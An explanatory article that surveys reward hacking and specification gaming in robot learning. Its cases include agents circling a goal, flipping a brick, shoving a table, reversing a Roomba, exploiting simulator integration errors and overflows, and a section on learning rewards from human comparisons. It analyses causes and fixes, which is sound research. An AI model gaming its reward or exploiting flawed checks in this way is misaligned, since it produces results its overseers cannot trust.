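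The agent learned never to stop. It entered the 1-metre circle, turned the right way to collect the reward, left the circle, turned back where turning the wrong way had no penalty, and entered again to repeat the cycle.

In the best case, a lap takes 14 steps: one into the circle, six turns, one out of it and six turns back. The six turns inside earn π, or about 3.14, and the time penalty is 0.14, so a lap earns 3.0. An episode can last 1,000 steps, enough for 71 laps and a reward of about 213, whereas stopping correctly earns 10. Even discounted at γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 22. The progress term contributes almost nothing, because the agent gains 25 centimetres on the way in and loses them on the way out.

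This description of the lap assumes that θ compares the agent's heading with the direction of the camera in the photo. Yadav and colleagues describe θ as the angle to the goal's location. But in open space, an agent that can only drive forwards has to face away from that location to leave the circle, so it would lose any reward it had gained by turning before it got out. The reward therefore probably used the camera's direction.

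Their fix is to define the angle everywhere. A equals θ inside the circle and π, the worst possible value, outside it. The new reward term at each step is A before the step minus A after it. An agent that enters facing the wrong way gets 0 for entering, π for turning round and −π for leaving, so the term sums to zero over a lap and the agent still incurs the time penalty. This is potential-based shaping with −A as the potential and γ = 1.

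The best version of the agent reached the goal in 76.5 percent of test episodes with the old reward and 82.0 percent with the new one. A score that also accounts for route length rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures probably understate the damage from the old reward, because Yadav and colleagues report each agent at the point in training where its success rate was highest. After 300 million of the 500 million training steps, the agent with the old reward began to exploit it, and its training reward shot up while its success rate dropped sharply.

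An agent with a smaller network and no visual pretraining succeeded about as often with either reward, 60.6 percent of the time with the old and 59.9 percent with the new, though its routes were more efficient with the new one. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loophole because it shows up only when training is large enough. If so, a reward that has worked in several published experiments may still have a loophole that those agents didn't find.

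### The same shaping on a running humanoid

Most robot rewards don't use potentials. To keep a walking robot's body upright, engineers usually add a reward at every time step for being upright. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compares this direct form with the potential-based form of the same reward terms. The robot was a simulated MIT Humanoid with ten moving leg joints, which had to run and turn at commanded speeds.

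The researchers first tuned a baseline reward, mainly for matching the commanded speeds, and kept it fixed. They then added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. One group of robots received each term directly, another received only the change in each term from step to step, and a third received the baseline reward alone. Each group had ten training runs, and the researchers compared the groups on the baseline reward only.

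All three groups learned to run about equally well. The potential-based group did slightly better and learned faster, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. The robots with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had specified. Those with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 metres, so the shaping had less influence on how they ended up moving.

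Potential-based and direct shaping differed most clearly when the researchers varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The robots with potential-based shaping coped with nearly all of these changes. When direct shaping was weighted heavily, the robots optimized the shaping term and ran worse. The term for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

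A robot that matches the commanded speeds perfectly earns 15 per step. The direct term for being upright has a tuned weight of 5, so at ten times that weight the robot can earn 50 per step just by staying upright. The potential-based term has a tuned weight of 1. At ten times that weight, it can add no more than 10 over the whole episode, because only the first and last states affect its total.

That calculation uses γ = 1 in the shaping term, as Jeon and colleagues did. They left the discount out of that term because including it made learning unstable, although the algorithm itself used γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The loss is small, because the undiscounted term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is a direct reward at one hundredth of the strength. The repaired navigation reward also leaves out the discount.

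More recent results show that converting a reward into potential form doesn't reliably speed up or improve learning. *MAPL* (2026) learns a locomotion reward from preferences and uses differences in potential. On four locomotion tasks, removing the potential differences made its robots learn much more slowly and end up much worse, a far larger effect than in the humanoid experiment. But when the researchers added potential differences to two competing methods, training often became unstable or stopped improving early. The researchers attribute this to how those methods construct their rewards.

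In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, robots trained with the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The correction is consistent with the theorem, because the robots trained with potential-based shaping also scored higher on the baseline reward. Training without shaping had got stuck on a worse gait, and shaping helped the algorithm find a better one under the same reward.

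A bad gait can score as well as a good one. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a simple reward for moving at a commanded speed. It learned to vibrate its legs, and its return was similar to a trotting robot's. A simulated two-legged walker with a similar reward dragged its torso along the ground. Potential-based shaping might happen to steer training towards the trot, but the two gaits would still score about the same. To make the trot score higher, a designer has to change what the reward measures, and the conventional reward that Xing and colleagues used for comparison needed 21 separately tuned terms. Their own method keeps the simple reward and mixes in simulated experience from a hand-designed controller that already trots. When a quarter of the stored experience came from that controller, the robot learned to trot in all five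 training runs.

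## Rewards that measure the wrong point, sensor or event

To reward a robot for lifting a brick, a designer has to pick something to measure, such as the height of one point on the brick. The robot may then learn to raise that point while the brick stays on the table.

### The underside of a Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained the simulated arm that flipped its Lego block. The arm was modelled on a real one in their laboratory and had six joints and three fingers. Its task was to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on a second. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

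With only a sparse reward for stacked bricks, the agent learned nothing, so the researchers added rewards for the stages in between:

| Stage | What the reward measures | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the first brick | Distance from the brick to the point where the fingertips would meet | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reaching it | Whether that point is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping it | Whether the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
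| Carrying it | Distance from the grasped brick to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking it | Whether the bricks are stacked | 1 |

The agent flipped the brick to collect the reward for grasping. Popov and colleagues used height as evidence of a grasp, reasoning that the brick could be 3 centimetres up only if the arm was holding it. But at one point while designing the reward, they calculated the reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick", which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face.

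When the brick sits upright on the table, its bottom face is at height 0. Turning the brick over raises that face to the brick's full height. If the brick were 4 centimetres tall, the face would then clear a 3-centimetre threshold without any lifting.

The smallest fix is to measure the height of the brick's lowest point, whichever part that is. This height stays at 0 when the brick is turned over and rises when the brick is lifted. Measuring the height of the centre would be less safe, because standing a long brick on its end also raises its centre.

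Popov and colleagues don't describe their fix. They presumably corrected the reference point, since their final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. This describes a finished stack, but the fault in the original experiment was in an intermediate reward. The reward for the finished stack may have been correct.

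If the rewards were already the ones in the table, stacking earned more than flipping. An agent that flips the brick after 20 steps and then waits earns 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5. An agent that finishes stacking after 50 steps earns at least 100. But flipping the brick earns as much as holding it in the air and takes far less skill, so an agent that hasn't yet discovered stacking gets no extra reward for lifting the brick instead.

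Potential-based shaping would have weakened this incentive, because the agent would have received the 0.25 roughly once, for entering the grasped state, instead of at every step it stayed there.

The researchers ran into two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the agent grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

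A rough calculation shows why an agent might keep holding the brick instead of trying to stack it. With 60 steps left, holding the brick earns a total of 15. Suppose stacking takes 10 steps without any reward and then earns 1 for each of the last 50, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Trying then earns more on average only if the agent succeeds more than 30 percent of the time, which an agent early in training won't. The rising reward for carrying the brick narrows the gap between holding and trying. In the researchers' comparison, agents rewarded only for reaching, grasping and stacking got no further than grasping, while those that also had the smoothly varying rewards learned the whole task.

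Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without intermediate rewards. They started each training episode at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller, so the arm sometimes began just before stacking the bricks. Rewarding only the completed stack was then enough, and every training run produced a reliable controller within a million steps. This method removes the grasping reward and its reference point, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

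### A block that travelled with its table

In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm has to push a block across a table to a target position. In 2018 a user named Chopra reported on GitHub that a trained arm had moved the table instead. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, does not give the exact reward.

The reward was probably close to the one in the current version of the environment, which the Farama Foundation publishes. In that version, the block counts as reaching the target when it is less than 5 centimetres away. An alternative dense reward is the negative of the distance between the block and the target.

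Both rewards depend on where the block is relative to the target, not on how it got there. Suppose the target is 12 centimetres to the left of the block. If the arm shoves the table 8 centimetres to the left and the block moves with it, the block ends up 4 centimetres from the target and the arm has succeeded. This works only if the target is fixed relative to the room rather than the table.

The smallest change is therefore to attach the target to the table. Shoving the table would then move the block and the target together, without changing the distance between them. Fixing the table to the floor would also work, and is easy in a simulator.

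The training method may have made the trick easier to find. The arm learned with hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts as successes. If the arm bumped the table by accident and the block moved, the algorithm would have counted that as a success at moving the block.

The trick doesn't seem to depend on an error in the simulated physics. A strong real arm could also push a light table, and a camera on the wall would show the block in the right place.

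### Bumpers on one side only

A hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged triggering the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back.

The evidence for this popular story is a single social media post, quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*. The post gives no reward values or measurements. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for the Lego arm.

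Suppose the Roomba earns 1 per step for driving at full speed in either direction and loses 10 whenever it presses a bumper. If it drives forwards and hits something every 20 steps, it averages 0.5 per step. If it drives backwards and hits things just as often, it averages up to 1, because none of those collisions press a bumper.

The smallest change to the reward is to count only forward speed, so that reversing earns nothing. That would stop this behaviour, but the robot could still scrape furniture with any part of its body that has no sensor. A better measure would detect collisions on any side, for instance by checking whether the robot has stopped while its wheels are still driving.

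The front bumper was a reasonable sensor as long as the robot drove forwards, but the reward did not require the robot to drive that way. A simulated hand exploited a similar blind spot by moving between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

### Things that had not touched the ground

Some rewards depend on an event that should not happen, such as a dropped object hitting the floor. The robot can then prevent or delay that event without doing the task.

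According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a simulated pancake-making robot from 2018 learned to throw its pancake as high as possible to maximise the time before it hit the ground. A pancake that rises 1 metre above the pan takes about 0.9 seconds to return to the pan's level, and one that rises 4 metres takes about 1.8 seconds. If the robot earned a fixed reward for every step before the pancake landed, harder throws earned slightly more.

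A robot that kept the pancake in its pan would never drop it, so it should have scored even better. Either time in the pan didn't count, or the robot hadn't learned to hold the pan steady. The second explanation is plausible because an untrained arm jerks about and soon loses the pancake, and the algorithm can discover early that throwing it higher improves the score. If so, the throw, like the inspection robot's idling, was partly a failure to learn.

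The smallest change is to reward the robot for where the pancake lands rather than for how long it stays up. An article hosted by Unity, the company behind a widely used game engine, describes a version of the robot that has to land the pancake on a plate, so a high throw is of no use unless it comes down in the right place. The plate stayed still until the reward rose above 60. The developer then began to move it between attempts, by 0.4 metres at first and later by 0.8 and then 1.2.

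For his article *evolving stable strategies* (2017), David Ha, then at Google Brain, trained a small four-legged robot called the Minitaur in simulation to walk while carrying a ball on its back. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot let the ball drop into one of its leg joints and then wiggled across the floor without the ball ever falling to the ground.

If the reward measured progress until the ball hit the ground, wedging the ball in a joint was safer than carrying it on the robot's back, where it could roll off at any step. The gait looks worse with the ball wedged, but the reward didn't measure appearance.

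Ha used an evolutionary algorithm that compares only total rewards, so two controllers that cover the same distance get the same score, wherever they keep the ball. A method that used the reward at every step would have had the same problem, because no step's reward would have depended on the ball's position either.

The fix is to measure the ball's position relative to the robot's back instead of the floor. An attempt could then end as soon as the ball was no longer above the back, whether it was on the ground or in a leg joint.

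### Creatures that scored by toppling over

In all the cases so far, the designer chose the robot's body and the algorithm could change only its behaviour. Some experiments let the algorithm change the body too.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures. When he selected them for speed, some evolved to be very tall and reached high speeds by falling over.

Height helped because a taller body picks up more speed as it falls over. If a thin, uniform pole of length L tips over with its foot in place, its top hits the ground at a speed of √(3gL). This is about 5.4 metres per second for a 1-metre pole and about 17 for a 10-metre pole. The middle of the pole moves half as fast as the top. A creature four times as tall therefore reaches twice the speed, without coordinating any limbs.

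Sims wanted creatures that could travel, but a fall happens only once. The smallest change is to let each creature collapse and come to rest before measuring its speed. A longer test also helps, but only if height is limited. A falling pole of height L moves its midpoint forward by L/2. In a 10-second test, a creature that walks at half a metre per second covers 5 metres, which is farther than a falling pole gets only if the pole is less than 10 metres tall.

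Krčah's creatures, from 2008, evolved a similar trick for jumping. Their score was the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This seems like a sensible way to check that the whole creature has left the ground, since a creature could raise its head just by stretching. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over, which swung the lowest block into the air.

Suppose one creature jumps and lifts its whole body half a metre. Another creature, with a 3-metre pole, can raise the block that started lowest by up to about 3 metres while its other end rests on the ground, so it scores up to six times as much.

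Krčah's reward has the same fault as the one for the Lego arm. Both measure the height of a part that starts at the bottom, and both robots scored by flipping that part to the top. Both rewards should instead use the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment. The flipping creature would then score 0 as long as any part of it touched the ground.

### Limits on the body

*Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) gives the fullest account of why such experiments need limits. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged walker had to cross uneven terrain within a time limit without falling over. Ha let the algorithm learn the length and width of the walker's four leg segments together with its controller, but kept the weight of the head and the way the joints worked fixed.

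He also kept every dimension within 75 percent of its original value by multiplying the original dimension by 1 + 0.75 tanh(w), where w is a number that the algorithm learns. This multiplier stays between 0.25 and 1.75 for any value of w.

With these limits, the redesigned walkers' average score across ten training runs rose from 345 to 354 on an easy course and from 300 to 326 on a harder course with obstacles and pits. In one representative run, the algorithm solved the hard course in 12 hours instead of 40. On the easy course, the walker used its legs like springs to hop along.

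Without the limits, the algorithm gave the walker extremely long legs, and it reached the goal by falling forward. In that version Ha multiplied each dimension by exp(w), which has no upper limit. Suppose the course is 30 times as long as the original legs. A walker whose legs are 1.75 times as long covers less than 6 percent of the course by falling over. With exp(w), w = 3.4 makes the legs about 30 times as long, so the walker reaches the end in one fall.

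A designer could prevent this without restricting the body by requiring the walker to be on its feet when it reaches the goal. Measuring progress in leg lengths would also remove the benefit of falling, but it would give very small walkers an advantage that the designer may not want.

Sims, Krčah and Ha all used measurements that depended on an assumption about the body. For example, judging a walker by how far its body has moved is reasonable if its legs are short compared with the course. This assumption can go unstated when the designer fixes the body, but an algorithm that controls the body's design can make it false.

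Letting the search change the robot's body can therefore add loopholes without removing any. Every controller that could exploit the reward with the original body is still available, along with others that work only with a different body. The highest possible score is at least as high as before, but the design that earns it may be useless. Ha warns that such a search can easily produce unrealistic designs, including ones that exploit errors in the simulated physics. He suggests this may be why later researchers restricted bodies to, for example, soft cubes or frames made of pipes.

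His own results suggest that the length limit, rather than the reward, decided how long some of the leg parts became. On the hard course, each part started at 34 units and could grow to 59.5. In the representative run, two of the four parts ended at 59.3 and 58.9.

Ha acknowledges that, with these limits, his method can only adjust an existing design and can't invent new kinds of bodies as Sims's did. That may be enough for a designer who wants a better two-legged walker, but one looking for unfamiliar shapes has to leave the search more open and put more work into the measurement.

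A lower limit can matter too. In another experiment, Ha wanted walkers that used little material, so he multiplied the reward by

1 + log(original leg area / new leg area)

On the easy course, the legs shrank to 8 percent of their original area. If the logarithm is natural, this multiplied the reward by about 3.5, so the new walker could have matched the original walker's total with less than a third of its score. But it walked nearly as well, averaging 323 before the multiplication compared with 347 for the original, though its scores varied far more between attempts.

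No dimension could shrink below a quarter of its original value, so the leg area couldn't fall below about 6 percent of the original, and the multiplier couldn't rise above about 3.8. Without a lower limit, the multiplier could keep growing as the legs shrank, and a walker with almost no legs might earn more for being small than it lost by barely moving.

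## Exploiting the simulator, and what carries over to real robots

Physical robots are slow and expensive to train, so researchers generally train simulated ones instead, as Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues (2017) note in *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid Body Robots*. Evolving the Khepera's controllers for fifty generations took more than a day. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2025) trained a small racing robot for 48 hours in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, the equivalent of 60 days of driving.

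A reward function in a simulator works from simulated positions and speeds. If an error in the physics moves the robot in the rewarded direction, the robot gets reward for the error, and the learning algorithm reinforces whatever triggered it. Even an error that is very rare at first can become common this way if it earns enough reward. The racing robot trained for 15,747 episodes, so a glitch that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 would probably have turned up once or twice.

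### How a simulator computes motion

A simulator stores the position and velocity of each part of the robot and updates them in small steps of time. The simplest way to do this is the Euler method:

new position = old position + velocity × Δt

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step. The method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step, although in reality they keep changing, so every step introduces a small error. Longer steps and faster changes make the error larger.

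Many simulators handle contact with a separate rule: at each step they check whether two bodies overlap and, if so, apply a force to separate them. This force often acts like a stiff spring, growing with the depth of the overlap. Computers also store numbers with limited precision and a maximum size. A result above the maximum may become infinity, cause an error or, with some types of number, wrap round to a small value.

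### Soft robots that sank into the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells of different materials, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle. The fitness function measured how far a robot travelled. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes co-authored by Cheney, describes how some of these robots moved without crawling or walking.

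To save computation, the simulator set the length of its time step by the number of cells in the robot, with shorter steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the floor between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

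A simple spring model of the floor shows where the energy came from. Suppose a cell of mass m reaches the floor at speed v just after a collision check. By the next check it is vΔt below the surface and hasn't slowed down, whereas a real floor would have resisted it from first contact. The simulated floor now acts like a spring of stiffness k compressed by vΔt, so it holds an energy of ½k(vΔt)², although no work was done to compress it. Doubling the time step quadruples this energy. For a 10-gram cell and a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, it is a tenth of the cell's kinetic energy with a 1-millisecond step and two and a half times the kinetic energy with a 5-millisecond step.

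The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time step. They did not need to change the fitness function. The same system also evolved an inchworm-like gait, so distance travelled was a reasonable measure when the simulated physics was realistic.

### Swimmers that twitched

Karl Sims, whose tall creatures scored by falling over, also tried to evolve swimmers. According to Lehman and colleagues (Sims is a co-author), his simulator used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

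A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this can happen. In reality its energy stays constant. If it swings with angular frequency ω, the two Euler equations above multiply its energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

With a time step of 1 millisecond, a simulated weight on a spring that swings once per second gains about 4 percent in energy every second. A weight that swings ten times per second multiplies its energy by about 51 every second. This calculation shows why a fast twitch can gain so much more energy than a slow stroke, although Sims's creatures weren't weights on springs.

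Shorter steps reduce the error but don't remove it. With steps a tenth as long, the fast weight still gains about 48 percent per second, and the simulation takes ten times as many steps. More accurate integration methods are usually a better solution. After Sims fixed the faults in his simulator, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### A cheetah that cartwheeled until the simulator broke

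Half Cheetah is a standard test for learning algorithms in the simulator MuJoCo. The robot is a flat figure with one front leg and one back leg, and it is supposed to run to the right as fast as possible. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues rewarded it for forward speed. Some of their agents did cartwheels instead of running, and some of these went so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow.

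The agents used an algorithm called PETS, which learns to predict the simulator and plans with those predictions. It works as follows:

1. The robot moves at random for one trial of 1,000 steps.
2. Several neural networks learn from the recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. At each step of the next trial, the planner draws many sequences of actions and uses the networks to predict the reward from each. It then draws new sequences close to the best ones and repeats this several times.
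4. The robot carries out the start of the best plan, and the planner plans again from the new state.
5. After the trial, the networks train again with the new data included.

This procedure doesn't favour running over other ways of moving forwards. An agent that stumbles and flips over may gain some speed, and the recorded data then include that flip. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, an article by some of the same researchers, explain that a fall can become a successful cartwheel and that repeated cartwheels build up far more speed than running.

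The agents found this only after the researchers had automated the choice of settings such as the learning rate. The best automatic settings scored about ten times as high as those a human expert had tuned. One tuning method trained many agents at once and returned to an earlier version whenever performance dropped sharply. When the researchers used it to tune the planner, none of the agents learned to cartwheel, because the method kept replacing those that stumbled. The agents reliably learned to run fast instead, mostly scoring around 10,000. In the most successful experiment, the best cartwheeling agents reached about 50,000.

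The planner could have exploited errors in two places, the learned networks and the simulator. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a warning that such planners tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the environment the model predicts worst. But a plan that looks good only because of a bad prediction fails when the robot tries it in the simulator, and the failure becomes new training data. If the plan instead relies on an error in the simulator, it works there every time, so more training only makes the networks better at predicting the faulty physics.

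The agent earned its reward from its growing speed before the overflow. The overflow itself probably earned nothing, since it stopped the run. In Lambert and colleagues' example, MuJoCo issued a warning after about 40 simulated seconds that an acceleration had become huge, infinite or not a number. The cartwheeling also exploited the reward, which was given for forward speed rather than for running. A physical robot of this shape might be able to cartwheel too, though not at ever-increasing speeds.

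In an earlier case, an overflow did produce the score directly. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions created a force so large that the number storing it sometimes rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so the solution received a perfect score.

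### Contacts and sensors that misfired

Some faults are programming errors. When Sims evolved creatures for jumping, a few learned to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together. This triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

A simulated sensor can also be wrong. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) tested an agent called R2D3 on eight tasks in a simulated world. The agent controlled a first-person avatar, not a robot, but one task involved handling objects much as a robot would. The agent was in a room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall, and a door stayed open only while a block touched the sensor. The agent had to stack the blocks so that one rested against the sensor, then walk through the door to a large apple, which gave the reward.

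The researchers supplied 100 demonstrations by three people, all of whom stacked the blocks. R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the block stopped touching it. The agent could then walk through the door without stacking anything.

The reward in this task was sparse and measured the intended result, since the agent did reach the apple. Rewarding only the final result avoids the faults of intermediate rewards, like the one for lifting the Lego brick, but it doesn't help if there is an unintended way to reach that result in the environment. The demonstrations didn't prevent the exploit either, because R2D3 used them mainly to guide its exploration and could depart from them if something else earned the reward.

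### A racing robot that zigzagged

Sivashangaran and colleagues' racing robot shows what can happen when a policy that exploits a simulator reaches a physical machine. Its controller read 170 distance measurements from the area ahead and set the throttle and steering. The training took place on a simulated racetrack, where touching the boundary ended the episode. The reward at each step was

R = T²

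where T is the throttle, from 0 to 1. In simulation this gave the fastest learning and good lap times. On the physical robot, the same policy drove in zigzags. Sivashangaran and colleagues explain that it had learned to swing the steering rapidly from side to side, which exploited imperfections in the simulated physics. The real sensors and motors couldn't work at that rate.

They don't explain how the swinging raised the reward. It may have slowed the car in bends. The reward depended on the throttle, not on measured speed, so a car that could slow down by skidding would never have had to ease off the throttle. Swinging the steering also carried no penalty, like turning in the grid example.

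The revised reward was

R = −2 if the steering went from one extreme to the other since the last step

R = 5T² otherwise

The rule applies when the product of the controller's last two raw steering outputs, which range from −1 to 1, is −1. At full throttle, the robot now gets −2 for each step on which it fully reverses its steering and 5 for each step on which it doesn't. Under the old reward, it got 1 in both cases.

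The new policy learned as quickly and performed as well in simulation as the old one, and it worked on the physical robot without further training. The robot steered between boulders, tubes and potted plants in a laboratory, drove through a forest and avoided pedestrians. The evidence is descriptive and does not include a measured comparison of the old and new policies on hardware.

The new rule is also narrow. A policy that alternated between 0.99 and −0.99 would escape the penalty, because the product would be about −0.98, but the wheels would move almost as sharply. The trained policy evidently didn't do this. A more general fix would be to leave the reward unchanged and limit how fast the simulated steering can turn, as the real motor does.

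### An arm with a disabled gripper

Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) wanted a robot arm to learn many ways of moving a small box around a table. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects a good controller for each of many different outcomes. The arm learned to push the box, grasp it and throw it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close. According to Lehman and colleagues, the natural expectation was that the arm could now only push the box clumsily.

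The arm learned to grasp the box anyway. It first pushed the box towards its own base. It then moved the closed gripper closer and swept it quickly across the table, so that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. The arm could then move the box to a wide range of positions.

Krakovna lists this as specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues put it in their chapter on bugs that evolution uncovered, and write that it undermined the experimenters' intent. The argument for calling it specification gaming is that the experimenters disabled the gripper to rule out grasping, and the arm grasped the box anyway.

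But the goal was to move the box to as many places as possible, and the arm did that. The result would be useful to someone who needs an arm to keep working after its gripper fails, whereas the flipped Lego brick was no use to anyone who wanted a stack.

Lehman and colleagues treat a similar case as a legitimate solution. Another team wanted walking gaits for a six-legged robot that might suffer damage. They used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but in simulation the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had not meant to forbid walking on elbows, and an extra gait was useful.

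The gripper case therefore counts as gaming only if the experimenters meant to study an arm that doesn't grasp. If so, they should have excluded any controller that ended up holding the box, since disabling the motor didn't prevent grasping. If the goal was just to move the box, the trick was a legitimate solution.

It might not work on another arm, because an impact can force open a gripper whose gears turn freely when the motor is off, but not one that locks. Even ordinary movements often need adjusting after simulation. *From exploration to control* describes a method that learns a collection of arm movements mostly in simulation, then uses tests on a real Baxter robot to correct for differences from the simulation. The researchers tried it on throwing a ball and moving a joystick.

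### What survives on a physical robot

An exploit that depends on false physics should fail on hardware. A real floor doesn't return more energy than a robot puts into it, so the vibrating soft robots would have lost their free energy. But a physical robot can exploit a faulty reward just as well as a simulated one. The Khepera that drove in circles, the Roomba that reversed and the Lego robot that backed along its track were all physical machines, so their exploits came from what their rewards measured, not from errors in a simulator.

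A test on hardware can therefore reveal that a policy exploits the simulator, but a good score on hardware doesn't show that the reward is right. Failures on hardware can also be expensive, since a policy that swings the steering from side to side may wear out the motor before anyone stops it.

Training on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the result may depend on quirks of the equipment. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. A controller evolved on one robot could similarly depend on a worn wheel or a slippery patch of floor.

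Some behaviours are hard to classify before a hardware test. The simulated four-legged robot that vibrated its legs instead of trotting exploited a weakness in its reward, but the vibration may also have relied on how the simulator handled its feet. An engineer can investigate this by rerunning the trained policy with half the time step or in a different simulator. If the robot stops moving forward, the gait probably depended on the original simulator. If it keeps going, the same vibration might well appear on the real robot, and the reward needs changing.

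## Rewards learned from people, images and language models

In the cases so far, people wrote every reward by hand as a formula, but some tasks are hard to express that way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. A person can see whether a robot has done it properly, but would struggle to express this as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

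A formula also needs measurements. A simulator can supply the exact position of a brick, but a physical robot may need extra equipment to find it. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) mentions thermal cameras for tracking fluids and vision systems built to track particular objects. Designers need new equipment like this for each new task.

Designers can instead train a model to predict the reward from people's judgements or from pictures of the finished task, so nobody has to choose a reference point on a brick. But the learning algorithm searches for whatever raises the model's output, so the robot can exploit any situation that the model overrates. Even if the model predicts people's judgements perfectly, the robot can exploit mistakes in those judgements.

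### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people gave more consistent answers. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes it to raise the reward that a model predicts.
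2. A program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to fit all the answers so far.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The model's predicted probability that the person will choose the first clip is

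P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 73 percent. Training adjusts the model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. If the person chooses the first clip, the error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and the model changes only a little. If the person chooses the second, the error is about 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap between the two predictions.

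People make mistakes, so the researchers assume that one answer in ten is random. This caps the predicted probability at 95 percent, which limits how much a single wrong answer can distort the model.

Comparisons between two clips reveal only differences in reward. Subtracting 5 from the predicted reward at every step lowers both clips' totals equally, so it doesn't change which clip the model predicts a person will choose. But if the robot can end an episode early, that constant can make crashing the best option. Christiano and colleagues gave all episodes the same length and replaced early endings with a penalty, because an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task. Keeping the length fixed also makes the constant harmless.

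The researchers tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and hid the true reward from the agent. With 700 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on that reward. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's, though the researchers did only one run per task with people. Human comparisons worked better than the program's for a four-legged robot, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

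With the same method, researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, they also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person was answering. The person saw 900 pairs of clips, which add up to between 30 minutes and an hour, or at most about 1.4 percent of what the robot did. The model had to predict the reward for the rest.

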